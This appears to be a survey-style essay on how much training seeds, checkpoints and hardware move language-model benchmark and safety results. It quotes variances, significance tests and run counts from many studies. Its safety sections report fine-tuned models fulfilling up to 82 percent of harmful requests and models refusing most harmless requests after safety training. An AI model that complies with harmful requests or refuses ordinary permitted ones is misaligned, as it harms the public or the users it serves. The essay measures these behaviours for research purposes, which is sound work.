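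Across three seeds, the predicted limits for single models varied by at most 0.02, including the extra noise from extrapolating. The gap of 0.09 between the two approaches is more than four times as large. If developers cared only about the loss, one run per method would often be enough.

Developers usually care about what a model can do, which its loss measures imperfectly. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, notes that some architectures reach a low perplexity early by memorizing quickly and then do badly at complex reasoning. Comparing the loss of such an architecture with that of another would give a precise result, but it would not show which one is more capable.

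### Benchmark scores move more

Allen-Zhu trained a standard 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores were relatively stable on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), but moved by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 on BoolQ (yes/no questions) and 1 to 3 on most other multiple-choice tests. Scores varied more on tests in which the model writes its own answers, by up to 9 points on one that requires finding facts in documents.

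If these figures are the gaps between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviation across runs (σ) is about 1.4 points on LAMBADA, 1.1 on BoolQ and 3.2 on the document test, because the best and worst of eight values from a normal distribution differ by 2.85σ on average. Allen-Zhu treats a difference between architectures as meaningful only if it exceeds these ranges, which is close to the usual significance threshold of 2.77σ for comparing two single runs.

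One finding that passed was that architectures designed to handle long texts with less computation retrieve information less well than standard transformers. The tuning slightly favoured the lower-compute architectures, because Allen-Zhu reported each architecture's best score across the learning rates tested, and tried three rates for them but only two for transformers. If the rates made no real difference, the extra attempt would raise the expected best score by about 0.28σ. The lower-compute architectures did worse despite this advantage, which strengthens the conclusion.

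Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated a larger run. They trained ten models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B on 210 billion tokens, with different starting weights but the same data in the same order. The table gives σ for some of their benchmarks, averaged over 21 checkpoints, next to the standard error from the limited number of questions:

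| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | σ between runs | Error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
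| MMLU (exam questions), answer by letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, answer by text | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The assumed σ of 0.5 points therefore falls in the middle of the measured values. Madaan and colleagues observe that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval for a single model, but this compares one standard deviation with nearly two standard errors. The last column gives their intervals divided by 1.96 to make the two comparable, and σ is larger on 5 of their 14 tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, σ exceeds the standard error from the questions by enough to imply that at least 60 percent of the variance comes from real differences between the models.

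PIQA shows the opposite pattern. Each question has two options, so Jordan's formula for equally good, calibrated runs should apply. With an error rate of 23 percent, it predicts a σ of 0.79 points, about twice the real value. The ten models evidently fail on the same questions more often than calibrated runs would. Single-run comparisons on PIQA are therefore safer than the formula suggests, but the formula can't be relied on to predict σ from the error rate for language models.

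The two versions of MMLU use the same questions. In the standard version the model picks a letter from A to D, and these models still scored at chance level after 210 billion tokens. A model at chance level may pick one letter more often than the others, which shifts its answers to many questions at once and probably explains the large spread. In the other version, Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. The average score was nearly 12 points higher and σ was less than half as large. They recommend this version for small pretraining experiments.

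They also recommend measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On ARC Challenge, this raises the ratio of the average score to σ from 46 to 382, but most of that improvement is an artefact of including the score expected by chance. The average probability was 0.268, and random guessing would give 0.25. If we count only the part above chance, the ratio rises from 17 to 26, and on PIQA it falls from about 70 to 53. Probabilities are probably most useful where small models get almost nothing right, as on the programming tests where Magnusson and colleagues found them very helpful.

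### Seeds that go wrong

A standard deviation describes the variation between seeds poorly if most runs agree closely and a few fail. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. The seed set both the starting weights and the way the code shuffled and packed the documents. Accuracy was consistent between seeds except in two of the ten largest models, where the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final scores were unusually low.

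The worse of the two runs contributes about four fifths of the variance at that size. A regression by van der Wal and colleagues, which accounts for 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy, puts it about 2.8 standard deviations below the average of the ten runs and the other about 0.6 below. The largest deviation mathematically possible among ten runs is 3 standard deviations.

Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten runs, 17 include at least one failed run. A developer who happened to draw one of these pairs to compare two equally good methods would probably notice the jump in the loss, but with one run per method could not tell whether the method or the seed had caused it. Statistics of the weights, such as their average size, were unusual long before the scores fell. Even so, the researchers needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final accuracy reliably,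 which is too late to save much computing.

Even the models with similar benchmark scores answered some questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5.

### How large are the effects of methods?

Whether these spreads matter depends on how much the methods themselves change the scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences of interleaved brackets for 500 steps before ordinary text, and compared them with models trained only on ordinary text. They made twelve comparisons, one for each combination of three model sizes (500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and four mixtures of training data, and later extended some of them.

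With 3 billion parameters and a mixture called Marin, the bracket training raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.9 points. Four of those benchmarks also appear in the measurements of Madaan and colleagues, so we can borrow σ from there. With σ estimated from ten runs, two single runs have to differ by about 3.2σ to pass the usual test:

| Benchmark | Gain from bracket training | Gap needed with one run each |
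|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 0.8 | 6.9 |

The borrowed σ comes from a larger model trained on other data, but the gain on HellaSwag would still pass if the true σ were several times as large. COPA has only 100 questions, and a single pair of runs could detect only a very large effect on it.

The study also has a third set of runs, close to a placebo, in which the models spent the extra 500 steps on ordinary text. This should change very little, so the differences between these runs and the baseline are mostly noise. Across the twelve combinations of size and mixture, the differences in average score have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A gain of 1.9 points is more than four times that. Yamaguchi and colleagues also repeated the bracket and baseline runs with three seeds for this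 one combination.

The gain averaged about 1.2 points over the twelve comparisons, but on a mixture called OLMo3 it was −0.5 points with 1 billion parameters and zero with 3 billion. If the true gain were 1.2 points on every mixture, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 would rarely produce results that low, so the method's effect probably depends on the data. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not identify which property of OLMo3 was responsible. A developer who had tested the method only on that mixture would have rejected it, even with more seeds.

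The twelve comparisons follow the crossed design that Hurlbert described, and they are good evidence for the method even though nearly all of them used single runs. The gains vary between combinations with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.25 points.

For their longest runs, Yamaguchi and colleagues extended the training of three pairs of models, one of them with 7 billion parameters, and found a gain at all 14 points where they compared scores. Because the 14 points come from only three pairs, they are weaker evidence than 14 independent comparisons would be. If the two methods were equivalent, one or the other would score higher in all three pairs a quarter of the time. The average gain of 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter pair is about one and a half times the noise in the placebo comparisons, so the data do not establish that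 the method works at that size.

### Do shared seeds reduce the noise?

Giving both methods the same seeds would reduce the number of runs needed if it made their scores correlated. The measurements by Summers and Dinneen allow a rough check. If two runs that share every seed have correlation ρ, then fixing all the seeds, so that runs differ only in rounding, should multiply σ by √(1 − ρ). In their image classifier, σ fell from 0.26 to 0.22 points of accuracy, which implies a ρ of about 0.3. But the spread in loss rose from 0.0072 to 0.0083, which implies a negative ρ. Neither estimate is precise, and together they suggest that sharing seeds helps little or not at all. A change of method disturbs training far more than rounding does, so it should leave even less correlation.

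Language models can still differ when their training runs share either the data order or the starting weights. Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the same data in the same order to make the comparison fairer. But when eight runs of one architecture differed only in starting weights, their benchmark scores still varied substantially. Kim and colleagues found something similar when averaging several models, which helps only if the models differ. Varying the starting weights alone gave most of the benefit, and so did varying the data order alone.

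It's harder to say what happens when two methods share both. The design of Yamaguchi and colleagues comes close, since the bracket-trained and baseline models begin from the same random weights. But the bracket-trained models take 500 steps on brackets before they reach ordinary text, and in the image classifier, about 300 steps were enough to turn a one-bit difference into a gap of 10 points. The three seeds at 3 billion parameters can't answer the question either, because the usual approximation for the standard error of a correlation, 1/√(n − 3) on a transformed scale, is infinite with three pairs.

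Until someone measures ρ for language models, a developer deciding how many runs to buy should assume that it is zero.

### Checkpoints as a stand-in for seeds

A single run produces many checkpoints without extra training, and its score varies from one checkpoint to the next. If that variation were as large as the spread between seeds, a developer could estimate σ from one run.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the spread in scores between runs is related to the spread between checkpoints within a run. They trained 20 models with about 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they averaged each run's score over its last 20 checkpoints and calculated the spread of these averages between runs. They compared this with the spread among the last 20 checkpoints of a run,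 or checkpoint noise. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82 percent of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86 percent of the variation in noise from data order. They therefore use checkpoint noise as a substitute for the noise between runs, since the largest runs are too expensive to repeat.

This correlation is across benchmarks, and it would arise even if checkpoint noise were a poor estimate of σ for any one of them, because a test with 100 questions is usually noisier by both measures than a test with 10,000. A developer can use the correlation to judge which benchmarks are noisier than others, but would need repeated runs to find the ratio that converts checkpoint noise into σ.

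We can see what checkpoints leave out by splitting a score in two. Let the score of run i at checkpoint j be

score = mean + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is a lasting advantage or disadvantage of the whole run and eᵢⱼ is the temporary fluctuation at one checkpoint. The spread among checkpoints of one run depends only on e, because a is the same for all of them. Suppose that a has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and e has one of 0.4. The final scores of different runs then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Averaging 20 checkpoints, if their fluctuations are independent, reduces it to √(0.3² + 0.4²/20), or about 0.31. A developer who treated the checkpoints as independent replicates would calculate 0.4/√20, or about 0.09.

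The placebo runs suggest that lasting differences do occur. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a difference "stable" if its average over six checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation across them. If a method had no effect and the checkpoints were independent, this would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. In the placebo comparison it happened in 4 of 12 cases on a test of recalling a list of words from earlier in the text, and in about a quarter of cases on the individual benchmarks. The extra ordinary text lengthened training by 5 percent, so it may have had a small real effect. But the placebo runs did better in some of the stable cases and the baseline did better in others, which fits chance differences that persist across checkpoints better than a consistent benefit.

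Averaging over checkpoints can still reduce the temporary part of the noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated the effect of bracket training on a grammar test in two ways, from the last checkpoint and from the average over six. The two estimates differed in sign in half of the twelve comparisons. For the average score on the other benchmarks, the sign of the effect never changed, but the two estimates still differed by about half a point.

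Measuring checkpoint noise also helps in choosing benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues divided the gap between the best and worst models on a benchmark by its checkpoint noise. This ratio accounted for 63 percent of the variation in how often results from small models correctly predicted which data would be better for larger ones. Neither the gap nor the noise alone was a good predictor.

A few checkpoints can give a misleading estimate even of checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues drew random sets of ten from the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters, and almost none of the sets had a standard deviation in MMLU scores within 20 percent of that for all 30. The most likely explanation is that a single odd checkpoint produced most of the spread, much as one failed seed did among the largest models of van der Wal and colleagues.

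### Does the spread shrink with scale?

The repeated runs do not show a clear fall in σ as models grow, so they do not justify a frontier developer taking the values above as upper limits. In the 1.3-billion-parameter runs by Allen-Zhu, most multiple-choice scores varied by 1 to 3 points across eight seeds, which implies a σ of roughly 0.4 to 1.1. In the 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues, σ was 0.41 on PIQA, 0.55 on SIQA and 0.80 on ARC Challenge, all within that range. The two sets of runs differ in data and length of training, which could hide a moderate trend in either direction. Among the fifty smaller runs, the only failures occurred at the largest size.

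Madaan and colleagues also found that the spread stayed roughly constant as their models improved with more training, and they suggest that their figures may apply to longer runs. Applying them that way seems risky for some tests. When they trained a model with 13 billion parameters, its score on the standard version of MMLU stayed near chance until about 800 billion tokens and then jumped. If the seed affects when such a jump happens, two runs of the same method could differ by many points while only one of them has jumped.

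For larger models the only published evidence comes from checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues measured the noise among the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At each size they also took a group of at least eight open models trained with about the same amount of computing, and found the gap between the best and the worst. In the table, each cell gives that gap and then the checkpoint noise, both as percentages of the average score:

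| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 18.0 / 0.5 | 6.1 / 0.3 | 5.4 / 0.3 | 2.8 / 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 19.3 / 2.1 | 8.1 / 1.4 | 3.3 / 1.4 | 6.4 / 1.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 11.8 / 0.8 | 6.2 / 0.8 | 7.0 / 0.9 | 4.6 / 0.7 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exams) | 24.6 / 1.5 | 16.8 / 1.0 | 9.8 / 1.0 | 13.6 / 0.9 |

On three of the four tests, the noise decreases between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and hardly changes after that, but the gaps between models shrink more. On HellaSwag, the gap is about 40 times the noise at the smallest size and 8 times at the largest, partly because good models already answer most of the questions correctly. A developer of large models may therefore find it harder to tell methods apart on these tests, even if σ is a little smaller. Harder tests help, since the ratio of gap to noise barely falls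 on MMLU Pro.

The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained appear to be the largest published set of repeated pretraining runs. Each took about 9 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. The largest OLMo 2 model took 1.2 × 10²⁴, more than a hundred times as many, and its developers trained it only once. Any estimate of σ for a model of that size or larger is an extrapolation.

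## How far reinforcement learning and safety results move between repeated runs

Post-training results sometimes vary less from seed to seed than pretraining results, as one might expect, since post-training starts from a finished model and takes far fewer steps. In other cases, the seed affected the results more than any of the methods being compared.

### How post-training adds to the luck of a run

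*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models that can zoom into an image or run code while answering questions about it. The reinforcement learning lasted only 32 updates, so good and bad luck had little time to average out. In each update, the model made five attempts at each of 512 questions, and the algorithm raised the probability of attempts that scored better than the others at the same question.

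If all five attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question. If the model succeeds at a question 10 percent of the time, the probability that its five attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵, or about 41 percent. At a success rate of 2 percent, the probability is about 10 percent. A good but rare approach is therefore reinforced only if it happens to appear among the attempts, and it then becomes more common. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) gives identical scores as the reason reinforcement learning failed to improve its model. On questions where the model was confidently wrong, its attempts all chose the same wrong action.

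Some behaviours are more exposed to early luck than others. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues derive how the share of attempts that use a tool, I, changes over time:

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Here C is the success rate of attempts that use a tool and D is the success rate of those that don't. If C and D are nearly equal, a small chance difference between them could decide whether tool use spreads or dies out. Overall accuracy, A, follows dA/dt = A(1 − A), so it rises in every run. The equations contain no randomness, but they suggest that runs could reach the same accuracy in different ways.

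Many safety results are also rates of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse a request. When a model is close to undecided, a small change in its weights can flip many of them in the same direction. The relevant cases may be few. Mendi and Bent studied an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides when to speak. They tested it on 400 moments, but their main model's reported rates of missed opportunities are all multiples of 1/38, which implies that speaking was the right choice in only 38. A rate near 50 percent from 38 cases has a standard error of 8 percentage points, not counting variation between seeds.

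### Where repeated runs agreed

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming-competition problems. A loose reward accepted any program that passed the tests with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, which lets slow programs through. A strict reward required programs to pass every test. The researchers ran both, and one reward in between, with three seeds each at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for the larger model, in percent:

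| Outcome | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.2 |
| Too slow or too much memory (hard problems) | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Wrong answer or crash (hard problems) | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 3.3 |

The strict reward halved the failures from programs that ran too slowly or used too much memory, but it produced more incorrect programs. Both differences are significant by Welch's test, even with only three runs per reward. One run of each would probably have been enough to show them, since they are 5.4 and 3.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. The success rates were also close and varied little between runs, which rules out a difference of much more than a percentage point.

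The 7-billion-parameter runs varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points in success rate, but the rewards ranked in the same order with every seed. This variation is still far below the 5 points Verma gives for reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs. Zheng and colleagues used much more compute and sampled 16 attempts per problem, which may have averaged out some of the random variation, but their models and tests were also different.

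Hu and colleagues' main comparison also held up, but the effect shrank. They fine-tuned one model on 2,000 examples of tool use and another on 320 of those examples, selected to favour more reasoning before each tool call. Both models then went through the same reinforcement learning. In the main run, the model trained on the filtered examples scored 69.75 and the other 66.24, a difference of 3.5 points. Over three seeds, including the main run, the filtered model scored higher every time, but the averages were 69.58 and 67.47, a difference of 2.1 points. These averages imply an average difference of only about 1.4 points in the other two pairs of runs. If the researchers pursued the filter because of the main run's result, 1.4 is the fairer estimate of its benefit.

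The standard deviation across runs was 0.19 points for the filtered examples and 1.08 for the full set. A t-test that assumes equal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference in averages, while Welch's test gives about 0.07. Three runs of each are weak evidence that filtering makes training more consistent, because estimates at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if the true spreads were equal.

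Hu and colleagues also tried to show why the filter works, but they used only single runs to do so. A random selection that matched the filtered examples in source, tool, number of calls and length scored 68.39, 1.36 points less than the filtered set. If its scores varied between runs as much as the full set's, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The evidence that the filter works is stronger, because it also raised the score by 1.7 points on a different, smaller model.

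### Where the seed mattered more than the method

The assistant in Mendi and Bent's study writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak. To test whether the decision depends on that reasoning, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler, and counted how often the decision changed. Before any reinforcement learning, replacing the reasoning changed 40.3 percent of decisions and cutting it off halfway changed 27.7 percent. They call the 12.6-point difference the dependence gap. It measures how much the first half of the reasoning helps keep the decision the same.

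They then trained the model with two rewards. An accuracy reward counted only correct decisions, and a faithfulness reward added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the reasoning. Each had three seeds, and the table shows the dependence gap in percentage points:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Faithfulness | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

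A researcher with one run of each reward would have had one of nine possible pairs of runs. The faithfulness reward has the larger gap in six pairs, the accuracy reward has the larger gap in two, and one pair is a tie. The differences range from 18 points in favour of the faithfulness reward to 5 points against it.

This researcher would not have caught the problem by running significance tests on individual decisions. The gap is significant by McNemar's test in all six runs, including the negative one (p = 0.0015) and the accuracy reward's third run (p = 0.00000025). Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run is the experimental unit for comparing rewards. When each run counts as one observation, the rewards' averages differ by 5.6 points with a standard error of 5.4. This doesn't establish a difference between the rewards, but it doesn't show that they are equivalent either, because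 reliably detecting a 5.6-point difference would take about 23 runs per reward.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a similar problem with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no sampled attempts. The researchers taught a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and trained one version three times:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Typical reasoning length |
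|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every accuracy effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions. They calculated that detecting their 6.3-point effect with 90 percent power would take about 11 runs per version, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

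The low score of the seed 43 model may be due more to the format of its answers than to its reasoning. The scoring program looks for a final line in a requested format, and 41 percent of that model's answers lacked one. A seed that changes how a model formats its answers can therefore lower the score on hundreds of questions.

The one effect on accuracy that held up came from a second phase of training on ordinary answers without reasoning. Some of 15 models trained with different data and schedules had this phase, and it lowered the score by 6.9 points on average (p = 0.0008). The effect is smaller than the range between seeds, but the estimate is based on many separately trained models.

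### Safety after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a public model on harmless data, and this can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable this effect is. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of about 14,600 ordinary instructions and answers. They used five seeds for each combination of model and collection, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and recorded the share of 440 harmful requests that each checkpoint fulfilled.

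Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding doesn't depend on the seed, though the exact scores do. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes fulfilled either 73 or 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed.

The seed probably does not account for all 9 points, because the models in these tests sampled their answers at random. With about 77 percent of requests fulfilled, random sampling alone could give the score a standard deviation of up to 2 points, and five runs would then typically span up to 4.6 points. The 9-point spread is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, data and number of passes. Differences between seeds remained, however, when Fraser and colleagues turned random sampling off.

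A spread of this size matters most when the difference being tested is small. Llama models were more harmful on average when they sampled their answers than when they didn't, but the ranges overlapped so much that someone with one seed might have found the opposite. Earlier studies disagreed about whether further passes through the data make a model more or less harmful, and single runs may explain some of the disagreement. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level. Developers also need repeated runs to test safeguards. If σ is 4 points, detecting a 5-point reduction in harmful answers takes about 10 runs per method.

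Some safety methods have effects so large that seeds hardly matter. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how often safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. They added harmless requests containing alarming words to the training data, and trained the model to make the same decision without its usual chat formatting. A 7-billion-parameter model refused 74.3 percent of harmless test requests after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 31.0 percent with both additions. Luck could plausibly explain a gap that large between two single runs only if σ exceeded 15 points.

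The researchers also tried each addition alone, which completes a small factorial design. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused:

| | Without formatting training | With formatting training |
|---|---|---|
| Without added requests | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| With added requests | 28.7 | 31.0 |

The formatting training seems to have had little effect on this outcome, so we can treat the two runs in each row as near-replicates. They give an estimated σ of about 2.5 points, with two degrees of freedom. The rows differ by 42.3 points on average, about 17 times the standard error. The effect would still be convincing if σ were six times as large, which is possible with so few runs.

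In the same study, the full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge from 63.9 to 65.8. Differences between seeds could easily account for a gain this small, so the claim that the method better preserves these abilities is less secure than the claim about refusals and needs repeated runs more.

### Repeating only the last stage

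Post-training usually has several stages, and developers can repeat the last one without repeating the others. Suppose that a score is the sum of a general level, an effect of the parent model (the model that enters the last stage), and an effect of the last stage itself. Let the parent effect have standard deviation σₚ and the last-stage effect σₗ. If a developer trains P parents with one method and runs the last stage m times from each, the average score has variance

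σₚ²/P + σₗ²/(Pm)

Extra runs from the same parent shrink only the second term. With one parent, the spread among the final models estimates σₗ and contains no information about σₚ.

The table assumes that σₚ is 3 points and σₗ is 4, and compares two methods that produce different parents. Each method gets six final models:

| Parents per method | Final runs per parent | Standard error of the difference |
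|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.9 |

Treating the six models in the top row as independent replicates would give a standard error of 2.3, less than half the true value. Spreading the runs over more parents helps, but each parent takes a lot of compute. For a fixed compute budget, the best number of final runs per parent is (σₗ/σₚ) times the square root of the ratio of a parent's compute to a final run's. If a parent takes 20 times as much compute as a final run, the best number is about six. The developer still needs at least two parents per method to estimate σₚ.

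Most of the results in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) come from one seed per condition, because more midtraining runs would have cost too much. Alignment midtraining means continuing a model's pretraining on documents that describe the values or rules it should follow, in the hope that these will guide its later behaviour. The models were midtrained on up to a billion tokens, then trained as general assistants. Finally, they were fine-tuned on at most 10 million tokens to assign ships to trade routes in an invented world, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew.

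Their most striking result concerns fine-tuning, the last stage. The researchers midtrained a large model on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Both versions came from the same midtrained model, so a quirk of that model that raised or lowered both scores can't explain the difference. The midtrained model might still have been unusually easy to sway, but this is unlikely because the researchers also found the effect in other sizes of model, and in the opposite direction for a model midtrained to prefer low prices.

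Testing a claim about midtraining itself requires parent models from separate midtraining runs. Baines and colleagues tested whether models would follow two rules that appeared in a charter used for midtraining but not in the last stage of training. Compared with midtraining on unrelated text, midtraining on the charter documents raised the rate of following the rules from 19 to 53 percent in the large model and from 26 to 37 percent in a model with 27 billion parameters. With one run on each side, the 11-point gain would pass a significance test only if the combined σ from all the stages were below 4 points. Repeating only the last stage could not establish that, because the midtraining run would stay the same. In a second setting, an invented programming language, the researchers state that their error bars come from testing a single midtraining seed per model, so the bars cover measurement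 error but not the variation between midtraining runs (σₚ).

Most of the other spreads in this section also leave out variation from earlier training. Zheng and colleagues started all their 32-billion-parameter runs for this comparison from one fine-tuned model, and Mendi and Bent started theirs from one public model. Fraser and colleagues tested two public models, each the product of a single pretraining run. Hu and colleagues say they repeated "each initialization" with three seeds, which could mean they repeated both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning, or only the reinforcement learning.

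The Greek study shows how a result can depend on the parent model. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24 to 2.5 percent, while a control trained from the same parent with random rewards showed no change. That is good evidence that the reward worked on this parent. But in the earlier test of three seeds, on a related version of the fine-tuning, the share ranged from 3 to 41 percent, and reinforcement learning could have made almost no improvement on a parent that started at 3 percent.

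### New answers from the same model

Retesting a finished model without retraining it takes even less compute. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out machine-learning projects with tools that check data and code. They ran each finished agent ten times on each of 25 tasks and report that "no retraining occurs between these repeats".

Running the same trained agent repeatedly works well for questions about that agent. One 35-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 69.2 percent of runs with diagnostic tools and 51.2 percent without them. Both figures come from the same weights, so the training seed cannot explain the difference, and the repeated runs reduce the noise from random sampling.

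Repeated attempts by the same trained agents can't show that one training method is better than another. Yu and colleagues developed a reward that gives credit for individual tool calls. On 30 outside tasks, the agent trained with it scored 24.6, compared with 19.2 for an earlier method of giving such credit and 18.1 for a reward based only on the outcome. Each score comes from a single trained agent, so more attempts would not show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

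The repeats also don't add tasks. If the 250 runs were independent, the 69.2 percent would have a standard error of 2.9 points. If the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, ten attempts at each task would give no more information than one, and the standard error for new tasks of the same kind would be 9.2 points. The true standard error is between the two.

### Steady scores and unsteady behaviour

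A stable average score doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with the strict reward, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while the rate of incorrect programs on hard problems had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The second rate should be noisier because it covers fewer problems, but with 123 hard problems and ten attempts at each, random sampling of answers could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. Most of the spread therefore seems to reflect real differences in how the trained models fail.

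Hu and colleagues found that models with nearly equal scores can behave very differently. They compared three sets of fine-tuning examples, which demonstrated one tool call, two or three, or at least four. After reinforcement learning, the models scored 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 percent, but they used a tool on 75, 21 and 5 percent of questions. These differences come from the method or from single runs of it, so they don't measure seed effects. But they show that a small spread in accuracy doesn't imply a small spread in tool use.

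The Greek study found the reverse. Accuracy moved by 7.7 points, while the language and length of the reasoning hardly changed. The language measure was already at its maximum and had little room to vary, so the steady length is better evidence that behaviour was stable. Developers therefore can't assume whether scores or behaviour will be more stable, and they have to measure σ separately for each outcome they plan to make claims about.

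Repeated runs matter most for small differences in refusal, format or use of reasoning, where a few habits can change many answers at once. They are also essential for any claim that a method is reliable. If a safety method works well in most runs but fails badly in one out of ten on average, three runs with different seeds would all look fine 73 percent of the time, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

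## Whether hardware changes the trained model

A developer can choose a new seed for every run but often has to use whichever cluster is free. The cluster can change the trained model through the way its chips round numbers, faults in those chips, or the software it needs.

If such an effect changes from run to run, it adds to σ, and repeated runs average it out. If it pushes every run on a cluster the same way, it adds to τ, the spread between clusters, which extra seeds can't reduce.

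### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Near 10⁸, the format can represent only multiples of 8. In the first line, the computer therefore rounds 100,000,000.000001 to 10⁸, which loses the millionth before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the millionth remains.

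Training a language model involves huge numbers of long sums, and the hardware affects the order in which the terms are added. One GPU might calculate ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs would calculate a + b and c + d separately and then add the results. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers may divide the training examples, the weight matrices or the long texts among GPUs, and each division groups the terms differently. Communication software then picks an order for combining the GPUs' results, based on the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. Some programs add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order can change even between two runs on one machine. Chips from different makers also round low-precision results differently, so their results can differ even when they add in the same order.

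Standard software settings for reproducibility don't remove these differences between chips. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and got different models (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*).

### One more seed, or a push in one direction

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, made an early measurement of how much rounding changes results. They trained an image classifier on one type of GPU, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with the same seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They concluded that rounding accounts for 74 percent of the standard deviation.

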